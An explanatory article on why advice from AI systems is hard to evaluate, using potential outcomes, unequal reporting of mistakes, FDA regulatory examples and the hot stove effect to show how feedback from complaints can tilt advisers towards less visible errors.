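# Asymmetric observability of outcomes when evaluating advice given by AI systems

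## What it takes to know whether advice was good

Asymmetric observability of outcomes makes advice hard to judge. Some bad recommendations lead to events that people notice and report, while others do harm that goes unnoticed because nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out. The problem is much older than computers and also applies to advice from doctors and careers advisers. It has become pressing for AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude because many people now ask them what to do, and because developers use people's reactions to the answers to train and test these systems.

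Suppose Ines, an accountant, asks an AI system whether she should leave her job. The system recommends staying, and she stays. Over the next year her manager piles on work, a promotion goes to somebody else, and she becomes miserable. This shows only that staying went badly. Judged by results, the advice was wrong if leaving would have gone better, and nobody knows whether it would have. The firm she wanted to join might have laid her off in March. A good year would have been just as inconclusive, since the other job might have been better still.

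Questions like hers are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations with Claude, the company's AI system, from March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives, and 26% of those conversations were about work and careers. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports an October 2026 poll of 2,000 British adults, in which 21% used chatbots for personal guidance and 54% of those users found it more helpful than family and friends. The 54% figure reflects users' impressions of the advice, and none of them had seen what would have happened if they had made the opposite choice.

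### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Statisticians have a notation for Ines's predicament. A potential outcome is what would happen to a given person under a given option, whether or not she chooses it. Let Y be her satisfaction with her working life after a year, on a scale from 0 to 10. She then has two potential outcomes, Y(stay) and Y(leave), and the effect of leaving, for her, is the difference:

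Y(leave) − Y(stay)

She stayed, and her score was 4, so Y(stay) = 4. The counterfactual, Y(leave), is the potential outcome of leaving. The advice made her one point better off if Y(leave) was 3, and three points worse off if it was 7. Her records, her memories and her transcript with the AI system would be the same in both cases.

In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The textbook section *Problem of causal inference* gives a medical example in which a patient on the standard treatment lives another four years and never learns that a new operation would have killed her within one. At least half of the information needed to measure an individual effect is always missing. More careful record-keeping can't supply it, and neither can trying the other option later. If Ines leaves after her bad year, she will be more tired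 and the job market will be different, so she will learn the effect of leaving a year later.

To use this notation, an evaluator must also specify the options. "Leave" might mean leaving for a firm offer, or leaving with two months' savings and no plan, and these have different potential outcomes. An evaluator who has not said which is meant has not defined the outcome, let alone found its value. If an adviser with millions of users sends thousands of accountants after the same few vacancies, Y(leave) for each of them also depends on what the others do. The simple notation is valid only when each person's outcome does not depend on other people's choices.

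Researchers can estimate the average effect of leaving across many people. The average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, so this effect is the average of Y(leave) minus the average of Y(stay). Researchers can estimate the first average from people who left and the second from people who stayed, provided that the two groups are alike in everything else that affects their outcomes.

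Comparing people who left their jobs with people who stayed shows the effect of leaving only if the two groups are otherwise similar. Imagine 100 employees, all of whom would score 5 on some outcome measure if they stayed. Half have a good offer in hand and would score 7 if they left. The other half have no offer and would score 3, so the average effect of leaving is zero. If people choose for themselves and only those with offers leave, the leavers average 7 and the stayers 5. Anyone who concludes from this that leaving adds two points might recommend it to people without offers, whom it would harm. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, even on things nobody thought to measure. If a coin decided who left, both groups would contain a similar mix of people with and without offers, and both would average about 5.

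In the same example, an average effect of zero could mean that leaving makes no difference to anyone, or that it helps half of the people and hurts the other half. An adviser is supposed to tell these two groups apart. If everyone complied, an adviser that recommended leaving to everyone with an offer and staying to everyone without one would produce an average score of 6, whereas recommending the same choice to everyone would produce 5. It is therefore sensible to estimate the average outcome under an adviser's whole pattern of recommendations. This estimate can show whether the adviser does well by people like Ines, but not whether its advice was good for Ines herself.

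Luck would complicate the judgment even if somebody could look up both of her potential outcomes. Suppose leaving would have been worse, but only because the new firm's warehouse burned down. The advice to stay would then have been right by its result, though nothing the adviser knew supported it. Careless advice can turn out well in this way, and reasonable advice can turn out badly. Such luck tends to even out over thousands of cases, which is another reason to judge advisers on many cases. More cases do not make up for the missing potential outcomes in the same way, because people who choose one option usually differ from those who choose the other.

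### From the advice to the evaluator

So far we have assumed that somebody at least knows how things went for Ines at her old job. Even that is optimistic for the developer of an AI system, who learns about her case only if the advice influences a decision, the decision has an outcome, Ines reports the outcome, and the report reaches someone who evaluates or trains the system. Information can be lost at any of these steps.

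An evaluator may not know what the person did after receiving advice, because a conversation usually ends before the decision. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its study that chat transcripts do not show how people acted afterwards. If Ines had ignored the advice and left, nobody would have seen the outcome of the recommended option. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) models this situation mathematically. A decision-maker chooses repeatedly, an adviser makes recommendations, and an outside observer sees the result of a recommendation only when it matches the choice. If both parties pick whatever looks best on the information they have, the observer cannot tell from the record whether following the adviser would have led to better results.

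It may take years to find out whether a career change was a good choice, and by then a recession or a new baby may have affected the person's happiness more than the change did. An evaluator who asks early learns only about the first few weeks, but waiting makes it harder to separate the effects of the choice from those of other events.

Then the person has to report the bad outcome. She must notice that things went badly, connect this with a conversation from last spring, and think it worth telling someone. Ines will probably complain to her sister, who has no role in training language models. The reporting rate for a given kind of mistake is the chance that whoever evaluates or trains the adviser hears about it, and for many kinds there is little reason to expect that rate to be high.

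Even a report that reaches the right company can be useless if it can't be matched to the advice. On Claude's website, clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under any response shares the conversation with Anthropic, so the rating is linked to the advice. If the user writes "I should never have stayed" in a new conversation eleven months later, nothing links that remark to the original exchange unless somebody has built a way to match them.

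The losses at each step multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system gives 1,000 people bad advice. If 75% follow it, 40% of those realise within a year that it went badly, and 5% of those tell the developer, the developer receives 15 reports. If every kind of mistake had the same reporting rate, those 15 would be a fair sample of the 1,000, and a developer with enough users could learn a good deal from them. But if bad advice to leave produced 15 reports and the same amount of bad advice to stay produced two, the system would seem to err mostly by telling people to leave, and the developer would correct it in the wrong direction, or at least by the wrong amount.

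### Offering advice and following it

Ines might have stayed whatever the AI system recommended, in which case the advice had no effect on her, whether it was right or wrong. Anthropic concedes that it cannot tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. The effect of the advice is therefore unknown, as well as the outcome, and "does the advice help?" can mean either "is the advice right?" or "does it change what people do?"

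The effect of offering advice is the average change caused by giving people access to it, whether or not they use it. The effect of following advice is the average change among people who use it because they were offered it. A hypothetical trial shows how the two effects differ. A researcher takes 1,000 employees who are thinking of leaving their jobs and randomly gives 500 of them access to an AI adviser. Of those 500, 200 follow its advice and 300 do not. A year later, the average satisfaction scores are as follows:

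| Employees | Number in each group | Average with access | Average without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would follow the advice if they had access | 200 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Would not follow it | 300 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Everyone | 500 | 6.1 | 5.9 |

The effect of offering the advice is 6.1 − 5.9 = 0.2 points. All of it comes from the 40% who followed the advice, so the effect of following is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 points. This division recovers the effect even though the researcher never sees the figure of 6.5 directly. Nobody in the group without access had any advice to follow, so the researcher can't identify who would have followed it. If some people in that group had found the same advice elsewhere and followed it, the researcher would divide by the difference between the two groups' shares of followers. If those shares were 40% and 10%, an effect of offering of 0.2 points would imply an effect of following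 of about 0.67 points.

An analyst who ignored the random assignment and compared followers with non-followers within the group with access would get 7.0 − 5.5 = 1.5 points, three times the true effect. The extra point arises because the people inclined to follow the advice would have had a better year even without it.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 UK residents to different 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem reported following the model's advice. Those who followed it had gained more in well-being than those who did not, but the hobby group showed the same pattern, if anything more strongly. The randomized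 comparison found no difference in well-being between the two groups at follow-up. People who are ready to change something in their lives may both follow advice and feel better, as the researchers suggest, or people who report one good thing may tend to report another.

The trial does not allow the division in the example above, because the 59.5% of the hobby group who reported following advice were following advice about hobbies. The gap of 16 percentage points is therefore not the share of people who followed personal advice because they were assigned to receive it. The division also assumes that access to advice changes nothing for people who do not follow the recommendation, which may be wrong. Ines might read the case for staying, reject it, and leave with a much better plan. The effect of offering advice would correctly include her gain, but the estimated effect of following it would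 wrongly attribute that gain to people who followed the recommendation.

Which of the two effects matters depends on the decision. A health service deciding whether to give patients an AI adviser needs to know the effect of offering it, including on patients who will never open it. A developer who wants to know whether the recommendations are good is closer to needing the effect of following them, since a small effect of offering may only mean that few people paid attention.

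### Training on ratings and training on results

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training AI systems to give answers that people like, doesn't directly use any of these quantities. It starts with a language model that has already learnt to predict text and could produce many different replies to Ines, and changes which replies the model tends to produce.

The developer begins by collecting comparisons. The model generates two answers to the same prompt, and a person, often a paid rater, marks the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It assigns a score r(x, a) to each answer a to a prompt x, and training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices under the following rule:

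P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. The reward model is useful because it can score answers that no person has read.

In the last stage, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts too far from its starting point, because otherwise training tends to produce peculiar answers that the reward model overrates.

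Suppose that raters reading messages like Ines's tend to prefer a warm reply that recommends staying and talking to the manager. The reward model learns to score such replies highly, and the language model learns to write them. Neither Y(stay) nor Y(leave) is used in this training. The ratings may still carry some information about those outcomes, since a sensible rater knows something about jobs and managers, but each rating is a forecast by someone who will never find out whether it came true. The same limitation applies when a model does the rating. For relationship guidance, Anthropic had Claude write two responses to each of a set of invented scenarios, while a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Those grades could not be based on outcomes either, because the invented scenarios had none.

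The alternative is to reward results. This works well in programming, where the model writes a piece of code, a computer runs it against a set of tests, and the reward depends on whether the code passes. The developer can have the model write twenty solutions to one problem, run them all, and see every potential outcome within minutes. But Ines can live only one of her two years. A developer who rewarded the system according to how her year went would have to wait for the year to end and rely on her to report it. The developer would then have the number 4, but no way to tell whether it should count for or against the advice.

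## Which mistakes are seen and which are not

Whether Ines stayed or left, no one could observe the year that would have followed the other choice. This limits what a developer can learn about advice to stay and advice to leave equally, so it can't explain why one kind of bad advice would be discovered more often than the other. Two other problems can explain that difference. One option may produce no informative outcome, or both may produce outcomes but news of bad ones may reach more people for one option than for the other.

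### No outcome, or no report

A bank finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants the loan. Computer scientists call this problem apple tasting. *Apple Tasting* (2023) describes a set-up, dating back to work by Helmbold and colleagues in 2000, in which a learner must taste or discard each apple as it comes and never finds out whether a discarded apple was rotten. In a later variant, described in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner may choose which item to judge next but still gets no feedback after predicting a 0.

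This is one-sided feedback in the strict sense. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) adds hiring and college admission to the examples and explains that somebody who says yes learns about both options. If the apple is rotten, tasting it was a mistake and discarding it would have been right. Somebody who says no learns about neither option but still bears the consequences of any mistake. Ines's predicament is different because she learns about exactly one option, whichever she chooses.

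Whether a refusal has an outcome depends on whose outcome matters. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives a lender a reward of 1 − c if the borrower repays, −c if the borrower defaults, and 0 for a refusal, where c is a number between 0 and 1. A lender who knew that an applicant would repay with probability p should then lend whenever p is greater than c. The 0 is a convention, and Wei calls the real cost of a refusal "unknowable". But an applicant who is refused might rent for another three years or borrow from a cousin, and this goes well or badly for her. For an adviser working for her, both lending and refusing therefore have outcomes that could be observed, but nobody collects them.

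In unequal reporting, people experience the outcomes of both options but report mistakes on one side more often, because those mistakes are more dramatic, happen faster, or are easier to blame on the advice. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction for the prediction tools that judges, doctors and social workers use. It separates selective labels, where the data contain outcomes only for cases that an earlier decision let through, from measurement error, where the recorded outcome differs systematically from the one people care about. For instance, courts record re-arrests, which are a poor stand-in for reoffending. The framework does not cover generative models, but complaints to an AI company are a similar stand-in for bad advice, and they capture some bad advice far better than the rest.

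The remedies differ as well. Nobody can observe the year Ines would have had otherwise. A bank can correct strict one-sided feedback, at some expense, by occasionally lending to people it would normally refuse. To correct unequal reporting, somebody has to contact the people who never complained.

### Which mistake makes more noise

Suppose Rui asks an AI system whether to leave his girlfriend. If it wrongly recommends staying, he sees new evidence of the mistake every weekend, and each quarrel may remind him of the advice. If it wrongly recommends leaving, he can't see that the relationship would have recovered, because it has ended. He may be lonely, but he could be lonely after a break-up either because the relationship had worn him down or because he gave up a good one. A developer who counts complaints will therefore find more fault with advice to stay and nudge the system towards recommending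 that people leave.

This is a guess about what people notice, and it does not apply to every kind of leaving. If Ines had resigned without another offer and spent the spring unemployed, her whole family would have known, whereas the harm of staying in a dull job is small in any given week. In her case, the pressure could easily favour advising her to stay.

With medicines, this asymmetry often favours waiting. A patient who develops a rash the day after her first tablet will blame the tablet and whoever recommended it. If she waits and stays ill, the illness seems to be the cause, rather than the advice to wait. Both choices have outcomes, so the problem is again unequal reporting, but here the mistake less likely to be reported is waiting.

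An AI system can also decline to give advice. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take two medicines together. If the system wrongly says yes, the user has a written answer to show a journalist or a lawyer. If it refuses needlessly, the user guesses or goes without, and if that ends badly, the transcript contains no recommendation to blame. Needless refusals are therefore less likely to lead to lawsuits or news stories. But refusals annoy users immediately, and a developer who counts thumbs-down clicks will see this within seconds, well before anyone has taken the medicines. The same mistake can be reported often through one channel and rarely through another, so whether a developer is pushed towards answering or refusing depends on which channel it uses.

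### The drug regulator

Human institutions have long faced this problem, and the best-known case is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a web page by critics of the agency, argues that when a new drug makes a child gravely ill, reporters can film him in his hospital bed and interview his parents, but the parents of a child who dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured have probably never heard of the drug. The critics add that mistaken approvals tend to be corrected because they lead to complaints and legal penalties, while the pressure to reverse a mistaken refusal may never build up.

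The page quotes Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA until 1994. In the early 1980s his team was ready to recommend approval of genetically engineered human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because of how a quick approval would look "if anything goes wrong". One former official's story on a campaigning website is weak evidence of how a whole agency behaves. But it is an excellent illustration, because the supervisor had no doubt about the drug and still chose the option whose harm would be less visible.

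A refused drug combines both problems described above. Nobody in the country takes it outside trials, so ordinary use yields no evidence, as with a discarded apple. When patients who might have taken it die, their deaths are recorded as deaths from the disease. Use in other countries sometimes provides some of the missing evidence. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, mention oxaliplatin, a colorectal cancer drug that the FDA approved in 2002, after at least 29 other countries had done so.

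Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), recall a famous example of each mistake. Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes, and an FDA epidemiologist suggested that it had caused between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. On the other side, a researcher named William Wardell estimated that the late arrival of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, had cost more than 10,000 American lives a year. Carpenter and Ting warn that Wardell's figure had no rigorous statistical method behind it and that they know of no replication. Their own research has a similar gap. Their theory covers both mistakes, but their statistical analysis uses measures of mistaken approval only. (Readers who go to this literature should know that it labels the two mistakes "type I" and "type II", and that Viscusi and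 Zeckhauser use the labels the opposite way round from Carpenter and Ting.)

Vioxx also complicates the critics' account, because its harm was hard to see. Heart attacks are common among people old enough to have arthritis, so no single patient's heart attack pointed to the drug, and it took a randomised trial to expose the risk. A mistaken approval is easy to notice when the side effect is quick or strange. When the drug slightly raises the risk of something that happens to many people anyway, the mistake can be nearly as hard to notice as a mistaken refusal.

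The economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser think the asymmetry has made the FDA too cautious. In their simplest model, a drug raises a patient's chance of survival by i through its benefits and lowers it by r through its side effects. Someone who weights deaths caused by the drug w times as heavily as deaths it would prevent accepts the drug when i is greater than w × r. With w = 1.5, a drug that saves 15% of patients and kills 10% only breaks even, although it raises survival by five percentage points. Viscusi and Zeckhauser favour w = 1, which maximises the chance of survival, and argue that the FDA behaves as if w were higher.

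They include a story about Zeckhauser's wife, whose doctors were considering a bone marrow transplant for her breast cancer. The doctors told the couple that the procedure killed 4% of patients. They were reluctant to estimate how much it would improve her chance of survival, and when pressed they guessed 10%. On those figures, anyone with a w below 2.5 should have the transplant. She had it and recovered. One recovery can't show that the decision was right, but the doctors' answers are telling. They volunteered the figure for the visible mistake, a death caused by the transplant, but had to guess at the figure for a death caused by going without it.

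A regulator may assign a weight above 1 out of a sincere belief that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, even when both deaths are equally visible. Unequal visibility could lead to the same cautious decisions. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to make the less visible mistake more visible and see whether the decisions change. AIDS patients and their supporters came close to doing this on 11 October 1988 with a protest called Seize Control of the FDA. Two weeks later, the agency announced a faster approval process for HIV drugs. The timing suggests that the protest may have influenced the decision, though the agency may already have been preparing the change.

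There is little systematic evidence. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, found only 15 empirical studies, over half of them from two research programmes. Ten used the speed of a review as their main outcome, which is a poor measure of whether the decision was good. Carpenter reported in 2002 that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease had media coverage and wealthy advocacy groups, as one would expect if delay hurts the agency more when patients are louder. Studies of the decisions themselves have conflicting results. McCormack found that between 2010 and 2015, 81% of the FDA's disagreements with its outside advisers were refusals to approve products that the advisers supported. Daval and colleagues, whose data run to 2021, found that the agency approved drugs more often than its advisers recommended,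 which would not happen if it were always too cautious.

Publishing the FDA's rejection letters shows that the agency refused a drug, and why, but doesn't make it easier to find the patients whom the drug would have helped. Companies have also left much of this information out of their public statements. BioPharma Dive reports that the FDA once compared 61 of its rejection letters with what the companies told the public. The companies' press releases mentioned about 15% of the agency's comments on safety and efficacy, and in 11 cases there was no press release. In September 2025 the FDA promised to publish such letters promptly, but *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reports that the agency appeared to have paused the disclosures by November 2026.

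Institutions do not always lean towards doing nothing. Carpenter and Ting point out that family services face the same pair of mistakes, since they can break up a reasonably healthy family or leave a child in an abusive home. Leaving the child there is probably the more visible mistake. If a child dies at home after social workers decided against removing her, a public inquiry can follow, while a family may grieve a needless removal in private and officials can defend it as prudent.

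### Fewer reports from more mistakes

Suppose 1,000 people in Rui's position consult an AI system. Leaving would be better for 500 of them, and staying would be better for the other 500. The system gives the wrong answer to 20% of each group, and everyone follows its advice, so 100 people stay who should have left and 100 leave who should have stayed. Suppose also that the developer learns of 60% of the mistakes in which "stay" was wrong and 5% of those in which "leave" was wrong. Both reporting rates are invented. The table compares this system with two that do not distinguish between people.

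| What the system does | Wrong "stay" advice | Wrong "leave" advice | Total mistakes | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs in 20% of each group | 100 | 100 | 200 | 60 + 5 = 65 |
| Tells everyone to leave | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 + 25 = 25 |
| Tells everyone to stay | 500 | 0 | 500 | 300 + 0 = 300 |

A developer who replaced the first system with the second would see reports fall by more than 60% and might well take this as an improvement, even though the new system gives bad advice to 300 more people.

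The general rule takes only a few lines to derive. Let p be the probability, given everything the system knows about a person, that leaving would be better for them. If the system says "stay", it is wrong with probability p, and the expected number of reports is 0.60 × p. If it says "leave", it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected number is 0.05 × (1 − p). Saying "leave" produces fewer reports when

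0.05 × (1 − p) < 0.60 × p

which rearranges to

p > 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60) ≈ 0.08

A system that minimises mistakes advises leaving when p, the probability that leaving is the better choice, is above 0.5, while one that minimises reported mistakes does so when p is above 0.08. If p is 0.10, advising the person to stay produces 0.06 expected reports and advising them to leave produces 0.045. The second system therefore recommends a break-up even though staying is nine times as likely to be the better choice.

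The rule also explains why telling everyone to leave produces fewer reports than the more careful system in the table. That system says "stay" to 500 people, and 100 of them would have been better off leaving, so p is 0.2 for a typical member of the group. Since 0.2 is above 0.08, switching all 500 to "leave" reduces the number of reports. It removes 100 mistakes that would have produced 60 reports and creates 400 that produce 20. If the system could only sort people into these two groups, its "stay" recommendations would have to be right about 92% of the time to produce fewer reports than telling everyone to leave. Greater accuracy therefore protects against the tilt, though in this example it has to be very high.

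The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two reporting rates. Rates of 6% and 0.5% would give the same threshold, because the first is still 12 times the second. The problem therefore remains even if people report few mistakes of either kind.

The example understates the developer's problem because it counts complaints only from people who received wrong advice. Ines could complain about her miserable year even if the other job would have been worse. If 10% of the 400 people who rightly stayed complained anyway, the careful system would collect another 40 reports, all about advice to stay, and would look even worse.

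### Delay and reversibility

Reporting rates depend on when the developer asks. Leaving a partner usually hurts at once, while the harm from staying with the wrong one builds up over years. Suppose a developer contacts people after a month and hears about 30% of the wrong departures but only 10% of the wrong decisions to stay. The threshold becomes 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75, so the system that minimises reported mistakes now recommends staying unless it is more than 75% confident that leaving is right. If the developer asks the same people about the same advice after two years, when those who left have settled into new lives and those who stayed are still quarrelling, the threshold may be back at 0.08.

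How quickly harm appears can also change which medical mistakes are noticed. When an illness progresses slowly and the side effects of treatment appear quickly, people are less likely to notice when waiting was the mistake. But if a doctor withholds antibiotics from a patient with a dangerous bacterial infection, the mistake may be obvious within days. If the doctor prescribes them for a cold, the patient recovers, as they would have anyway, and credits the tablets. An adviser who wanted to avoid complaints would therefore recommend antibiotics too often.

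Mistakes are also easier to notice when a choice can be reversed. If Rui stays now, he can still leave in two years, and if he is then much happier, he has some reason to think that the advice to stay was wrong. If he leaves now, his girlfriend may not take him back, so he will probably never get similar evidence about whether leaving was a mistake. Counting complaints therefore makes advice to choose the reversible option look worse, even though being able to change course is a good reason to choose it when one is unsure.

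Viscusi and Zeckhauser calculate what that freedom is worth in a simple medical case. A patient needs treatment in two successive periods. The familiar treatment has a success rate of exactly one half. The new treatment could have any success rate from 0 to 1, each as plausible as the next, so its expected rate is also one half. A patient who uses the familiar treatment twice can expect one healthy period. If she starts with the new one and it works, her estimate of its success rate rises to two-thirds and she continues with it. If it fails, she switches to the familiar one. Her expected number of healthy periods is then

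0.5 × (1 + 0.67) + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1.08

The extra 8% comes entirely from being able to stop. The adviser who recommends the new treatment may get no credit for that gain. Each treatment has the same chance of failing in the first period, but when an unfamiliar one fails, the patient is more likely to blame whoever suggested it.

The comparison changes if waiting is the choice that people can't undo. A patient can stop taking a tablet, but if her tumour spreads while she waits, she can't go back and start treatment earlier. The evaluator is most likely to hear about the tablet's quick, reversible side effects, even though they may matter least.

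### The argument for a tilt

The general argument that unequal feedback will distort advice has four premises:

1. The adviser is sometimes unsure which option is better, so it makes mistakes whichever way it leans.
2. Mistakes in one direction are more likely to reach the evaluator than mistakes in the other.
3. The evaluator treats the mistakes that arrive as a fair sample of all mistakes, and silence as success.
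4. The adviser changes in whatever way reduces the number that arrive.

The conclusion is that the adviser will recommend the quieter option to some people who would have done better with the other one.

The argument requires some users to fall between the two thresholds, which is a stricter condition than the largely undisputed claim that advisers are sometimes unsure. If the system's p for every user were either below 0.08 or above 0.5, minimising reports and minimising mistakes would lead to the same advice. For questions about jobs and partners, some users probably fall between those values.

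Unequal reporting is plausible in most of the cases above, but it is often hard to predict which of the two rates is higher, and harder still to predict by how much. If the rates are equal, the tilt disappears, because the threshold is r / (r + r) = 0.5 however small r is.

An evaluator who knows the reporting rates can correct for them by dividing each count by its rate. The 60 reports about "stay" become 100 mistakes and the 5 about "leave" become another 100, which restores the true total of 200. The 25 reports from the system that tells everyone to leave become 500, so it no longer looks like an improvement. With so few reports, the correction is imprecise. Chance could easily produce three reports about "leave" instead of five, which would lower the estimate from 100 to 60. The correction also can't estimate mistakes that never produce a report, as when a bank turns away a good borrower.

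The rates of these mistakes are also hard to estimate well, because nobody can list all the mistakes without knowing what would have happened under different advice. Contacting people who never complained would show how their lives went, but not how many of them had received bad advice.

The last premise depends most on how a developer works. Training on raters' immediate comparisons doesn't involve outcomes, so reporting rates play no part in it. The argument applies where the developer learns of outcomes through complaints, lawsuits, news stories or surveys of past users, and somebody adjusts the system in response. A learner can also drift without anyone counting complaints, by avoiding whatever once went badly, which psychologists call the hot stove effect. The argument can't establish whether today's AI systems lean towards the quieter option, which is an empirical question.

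Even where all four premises are true, the tilt need not be harmful, because one mistake may be worse than the other. If wrongly staying does a person harm S and wrongly leaving does harm L, the best advice is "leave" whenever p is greater than L / (L + S). This rule has the same form as the one for minimising reports, with harms in place of reporting rates. If Rui's girlfriend were violent, wrongly staying might well be 12 times as bad as wrongly leaving, and a threshold of 0.08 would be correct.

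In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) did this sort of calculation for drug trials, using data on how much harm each disease does. By convention, a trial may have a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that doesn't work. They found that the best figure for pancreatic cancer, a deadly disease that had no existing therapy in their analysis, was 23.9% to 27.8%, so the convention is far too strict. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the convention is too lax. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a lopsided threshold alone that an adviser has gone wrong.

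Complaints are an imperfect guide to harm because people don't report mistakes in proportion to the harm they do. Serious harm probably attracts more reports, but a tablet that causes a rash may still bring in more complaints than a delay that shortens somebody's life by a year, because the patient can see the rash and knows what to blame for it.

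## How learners go wrong when only one kind of mistake is corrected

An adviser can keep a false belief even if it hears about every result of its advice, because its beliefs determine what it recommends, and so which results it hears about. Suppose a careers adviser suggests freelancing to three translators, and all three have a bad year. The adviser stops suggesting it. If freelancing suits most translators and those three were unlucky, no later client will try it and reveal the mistake. If the three had done well by luck with an option that is bad for most people, the adviser would have kept recommending it, and the next few clients' results would have shown that it was wrong.

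Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids even cold ones. They argued that people and organisations that seem afraid of risk or change may simply be repeating what has worked. This habit makes them most likely to reject risky options, which often start with a bad result, and new ones, which have no record to outweigh a bad result.

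### Quitting too early

Suppose a learner can choose between a risky option that gives +12 or −10 points with equal chance (+1 on average) and a safe option that always gives 0. The learner, who doesn't know these odds, tries the risky option, keeps a running average of its results, and switches permanently to the safe option if that average falls below 0.

In the first round, half of all learners get −10 and quit, and the other half get +12 and try again. Of those who try again, half get −10, which leaves them with an average of +1, and half get a second +12. After two rounds, the mean belief about the risky option is therefore

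0.5 × (−10) + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = −1.75

In the third round, the learners whose average is +1 quit if they get another −10, so five in eight learners have now quit. If the game never ended, about 87% would eventually quit, even though the option they gave up is better.

If learners instead see the results of both options in every round, an unlucky learner still switches to the safe option. But she keeps seeing the risky option's results and can switch back.

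| Rounds played | Share who have quit, seeing only their own results | Their mean belief | Mean belief of learners who see both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +1.00 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | −1.75 | +1 |
| 3 | 5/8 | −2.67 | +1 |

After one round the two groups have the same beliefs, because nobody's choices have yet affected what they see. The error appears in the second round. The lucky learners collect more evidence, which pulls their average down towards the truth, while the unlucky ones collect none. After three rounds, half of the learners who see both results also have a negative average, so seeing both doesn't prevent early mistakes. But after 1,000 rounds, only about 0.2% of them would still have a negative average.

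Denrell and March found that learners are less prone to the effect if they adapt slowly or imprecisely, or have unreliable memories. But they also persist with options that really are bad. In the example, a learner who insisted on three tries before judging would quit half the time instead of five times in eight. If the payoffs were +10 and −12, so that the option lost a point on average, she would still take it in each of the first three rounds, while a learner who judged after every try would take it 1.75 times on average.

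An AI system with many users has an advantage here. If it recommended the risky option to 1,000 people before anyone looked at the results, and their luck was independent, the chance of a negative average would again be about 0.2%. The danger is greater where early evidence is thin, as with an unusual illness or a new kind of job. In those cases it may also matter that one system advises everybody. Among a thousand independent advisers who learned as in the example, about 130 would never stop recommending the option, and the others could see how those advisers' clients fared. A single system that stopped recommending it would do so for all of its users at once.

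### Careful learners who still underestimate

People seldom abandon an option completely. A firm that has had bad luck with graduates of one university may hire fewer of them rather than none. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that learners who only cut back in this way still underestimate the option on average. In his example, a learner samples an option twice, with random results that have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first two results average above 0, the learner samples ten more, and otherwise only one more. The learner's final average has a mean of −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time.

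This happens because good starts are diluted more than bad ones. If the first two results average +1, they add up to 2, and ten more results with an expected value of 0 bring the expected average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, a single further result brings it up only to −2/3. In general, if k is the number of early results and n the number of later ones, the early results have a weight of k / (k + n) in the final average, and

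bias = Cov(early average, k / (k + n))

Cov is the covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to be low while the other is high. If learners sample more after a good start, a high early average gets a low weight, so the bias is negative. If they sampled more after a bad start, the bias would be positive and they would overestimate the option.

Learners can still have this problem if they give less weight to small samples, as a Bayesian learner does. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each possible value of the option and revises those probabilities correctly as results arrive. Denrell proved that the mean belief of such learners is right. But he also proved, for normally distributed values and results, that most of them end up with a belief below that mean if they sample more when their first impression is good.

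A simpler example shows how both can be true. Suppose 600 learners each face a different option. Half of the options are good (worth +1) and half are bad (worth −1). A first try gives an accurate impression two times in three. Learners with a discouraging impression stop, and the others continue until they know whether their option is good.

- 300 learners are discouraged. Of their options, 100 are good and 200 are bad, so each learner correctly puts the expected value at −1/3.
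- 300 learners are encouraged and carry on. 200 of them discover that their option is worth +1, and 100 discover that theirs is worth −1.

The mean belief is exactly 0, which is the true average. But 400 of the 600 learners have a negative opinion of their option, when only 300 of the options are bad. All the remaining errors are of one kind, with 100 learners thinking badly of a good option and none thinking well of a bad one.

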